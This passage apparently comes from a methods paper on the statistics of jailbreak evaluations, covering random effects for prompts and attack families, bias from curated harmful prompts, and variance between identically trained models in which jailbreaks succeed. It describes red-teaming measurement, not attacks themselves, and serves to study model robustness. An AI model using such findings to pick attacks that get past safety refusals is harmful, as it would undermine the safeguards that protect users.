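$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

is a cautious test of the claim that covers both. In a comparison of two training methods, training runs take the place of people and prompts the place of words. For Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B, the standard errors in the table imply an $F_1$ of about 4.9 for training runs and an $F_2$ of about 24 for prompts. That gives a $\min F'$ of 4.1, barely above the 3.8 that significance at the 0.05 level requires in large samples.

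Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that in extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. They also found that $\min F'$ was very conservative when people or items varied little.

A large sample of people doesn't make up for a small sample of stimuli. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, discusses an experiment in which more than 250,000 people received emails under only ten sender names, each associated with a Black or White identity. The original researchers repeated their analysis with each name left out in turn, but Mitterer argues that a mixed model with an effect for each name is a better check. *The generalizability crisis* describes the same problem across psychology, where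 researchers routinely treat people as random but rarely do so for stimuli, tasks or research sites. Jailbreak researchers tend to do the opposite, using tests that allow for variation between prompts but treat the attacks and models as fixed.

Some researchers resisted Clark's argument, and *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) still reported considerable confusion about how to analyse such experiments. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that some experimental designs allow researchers to treat items as fixed. Giving every model the same prompts is not enough to justify this, because it removes only the difficulty that the models share, and a new set of prompts could still favour a different model.

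A more serious objection for safety research is that harmful prompts are rarely a random sample. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, calls the stimuli in an experiment "only a random sample" of those the researcher could have used. But a small team usually writes the harmful prompts, copies them from older benchmarks or keeps the ones that worked. A random effect for prompts then assumes that they represent a larger population, which the researcher needed to show.

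Suppose models A and B each comply with 200 of 1,000 candidate prompts, and 100 of those prompts work on both. A curator who keeps only the 200 prompts that worked on A will find an ASR of 100% for A and 50% for B. That difference would be significant under every method in the earlier sections, and none of them could show from those 200 prompts that the two models are equally robust.

*Statistical models*, a chapter on analysing collections of texts, warns that random effects don't by themselves justify broader conclusions, which extend only to the population that the sample represents. Its companion chapter, *Statistical inferences*, says that without random sampling, researchers must use what they know about the selection process to argue that it introduced no bias.

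The objection is sound, but when a claim goes beyond the hand-picked prompts, it is still better to treat them as random, describe how they were chosen, and regard the interval's width as a minimum. Treating them as fixed would only make the interval narrower. Researchers can also create a real population to sample from. For example, HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, has 1,212 prompts that each place one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 attack templates. These requests and templates can be combined in 27,300 ways, and a random sample of the combinations would support a claim about all of them. A second set of prompts from independent writers would help to show whether the combinations resemble what attackers will send.

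### Two released models and two training methods

Training a language model also involves chance. Before pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, a random seed sets the network's starting values and the order of the data. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, also presents its examples in a random order. A developer who repeated the process would get a somewhat different model.

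*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured how much the set of successful jailbreaks varies between models trained the same way. The researchers pretrained three base models on each of 25 data recipes, then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models of about a billion parameters each. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used an automated judge to count the responses that weren't refusals.

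The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' overall rates, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. About half of the variation between models therefore came from chance in training. These shares are rough, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe.

Chance had an even larger effect on which prompts succeeded. After the researchers corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt, two models from the same base model had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same recipe, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for models from different recipes. Reusing the original seed raised the correlation only slightly. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed on their own hardware, the average correlation among the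 three runs was 0.844.

Using one model's rate to estimate its recipe's average gave a standard error of 3.44 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between recipe averages. One model per recipe is therefore a poor basis for comparing recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

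This is why a test on two released models can't support a claim about two training methods. Suppose each method has $b$ base models with $s$ post-training runs on each. The variance of the difference between the methods is then approximately

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{b}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{bs}\right)+\frac{V}{n},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between base models, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance between post-training runs, and $V$ the variance that one prompt contributes. More prompts shrink only the last term. With one model per method and unlimited prompts, the standard error would still be $3.44\sqrt2$, or 4.9 points, and chance in training alone could easily produce a difference of nine points. A study with one model per method can't even estimate this variance, because it has no second run to compare with the first. The 4.9 has to come from somebody else's models.

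Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that when judges favour particular systems, only adding more judges reduces the resulting variance.

Testing a five-point difference between two training methods with 80% power would take about nine independently trained models per method, if the standard deviation between models is 3.44 points. Training that many models takes a lot of compute. *Identically Trained Language Models* cites a study of 7-billion-parameter models in which each pretraining run took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. Repeating only the post-training takes less compute but also reduces the uncertainty less. If the variance shares also apply to the 3.44 points, the base model contributes about 2.7 points and the post-training seed about 2.1, and the squares of these add up to the square of the total. The standard error for a method tested on a single base model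 would then stay at 2.7 points or more, however many post-training runs were done.

Researchers comparing two post-training methods can do better by applying both to the same base models and taking the difference in scores within each model. This removes the effect of anything that makes a base model easier or harder to jailbreak under both methods. They still need to test several base models to support a claim about others.

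The 3.44 points may not apply to Llama-3.2-3B or Phi-4-14B, since larger models could vary more or less between runs. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and an audit of its labels lowered the average rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Released models aren't random draws from a training method either, since a developer may test several candidates and release the safest. These two models also differ in size, data and developer, and even knowing the training variance exactly wouldn't show which of these caused the gap.

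### Attack families and attackers who choose

For a claim about attacks in general, the sample size is the number of attack families, which is five here. Unlimited prompts in each family would lower the standard error of the difference between Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B only from 10.0 points to about 9.7. Detecting an average difference of 10.8 points with 80% power would take about 35 attack families.

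A large and consistent difference can still be detected with this stricter test. Mistral-7B's ASR is higher than Llama-3.2-3B's in all five families, by 12 to 60 points. Treating the five differences as a random sample gives a t statistic of 3.4 on 4 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.027 before any correction for the number of pairs.

Five groups give a poor estimate of how much groups vary. *Statistical inferences* simulates repeated studies that each draw five groups at random, with 100 observations per group and a true average of 50%. In one simulated study, the five groups happened to be very similar, so its interval was the narrowest of all, even though its estimate was about ten points too low. A jailbreak study could be just as misleading if its attack families happen to give similar differences.

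Attack rankings depend on the training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models*, the same one of HarmBench's 91 templates was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same base and 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another run, but in only 2.2% of comparisons with a model from the same base. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but this applied to both kinds of comparison, so it can't explain the gap.

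Even over a random sample of attacks, the average ASR would describe only an attacker who picks attacks at random. A real attacker can try several and keep using the one that works, so a model's highest ASR in any family is more relevant than its average. By that measure, Llama-3-8B falls from the most robust of the seven models to the fourth weakest, with 64% under obfuscation, and Gemma2-9B becomes the most robust with 56%. But five of the seven models have highest rates between 56% and 66%, and with 50 prompts per family the standard error of a difference is about ten points, which is too large to rank those five.

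The highest of several measured rates also tends to be too high, because luck partly determines which family has the highest rate. If a model had a true rate of 60% in all five families, the highest measured rate with 50 prompts per family would average about 68%. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the most successful family on half of the prompts and measuring its rate on the other half. Similarly, *Identically Trained Language Models* selected each model's most effective prompts on half of the responses and scored them on the rest. Even with this split, the result is only a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate, since the attacker may know an attack outside the five families.
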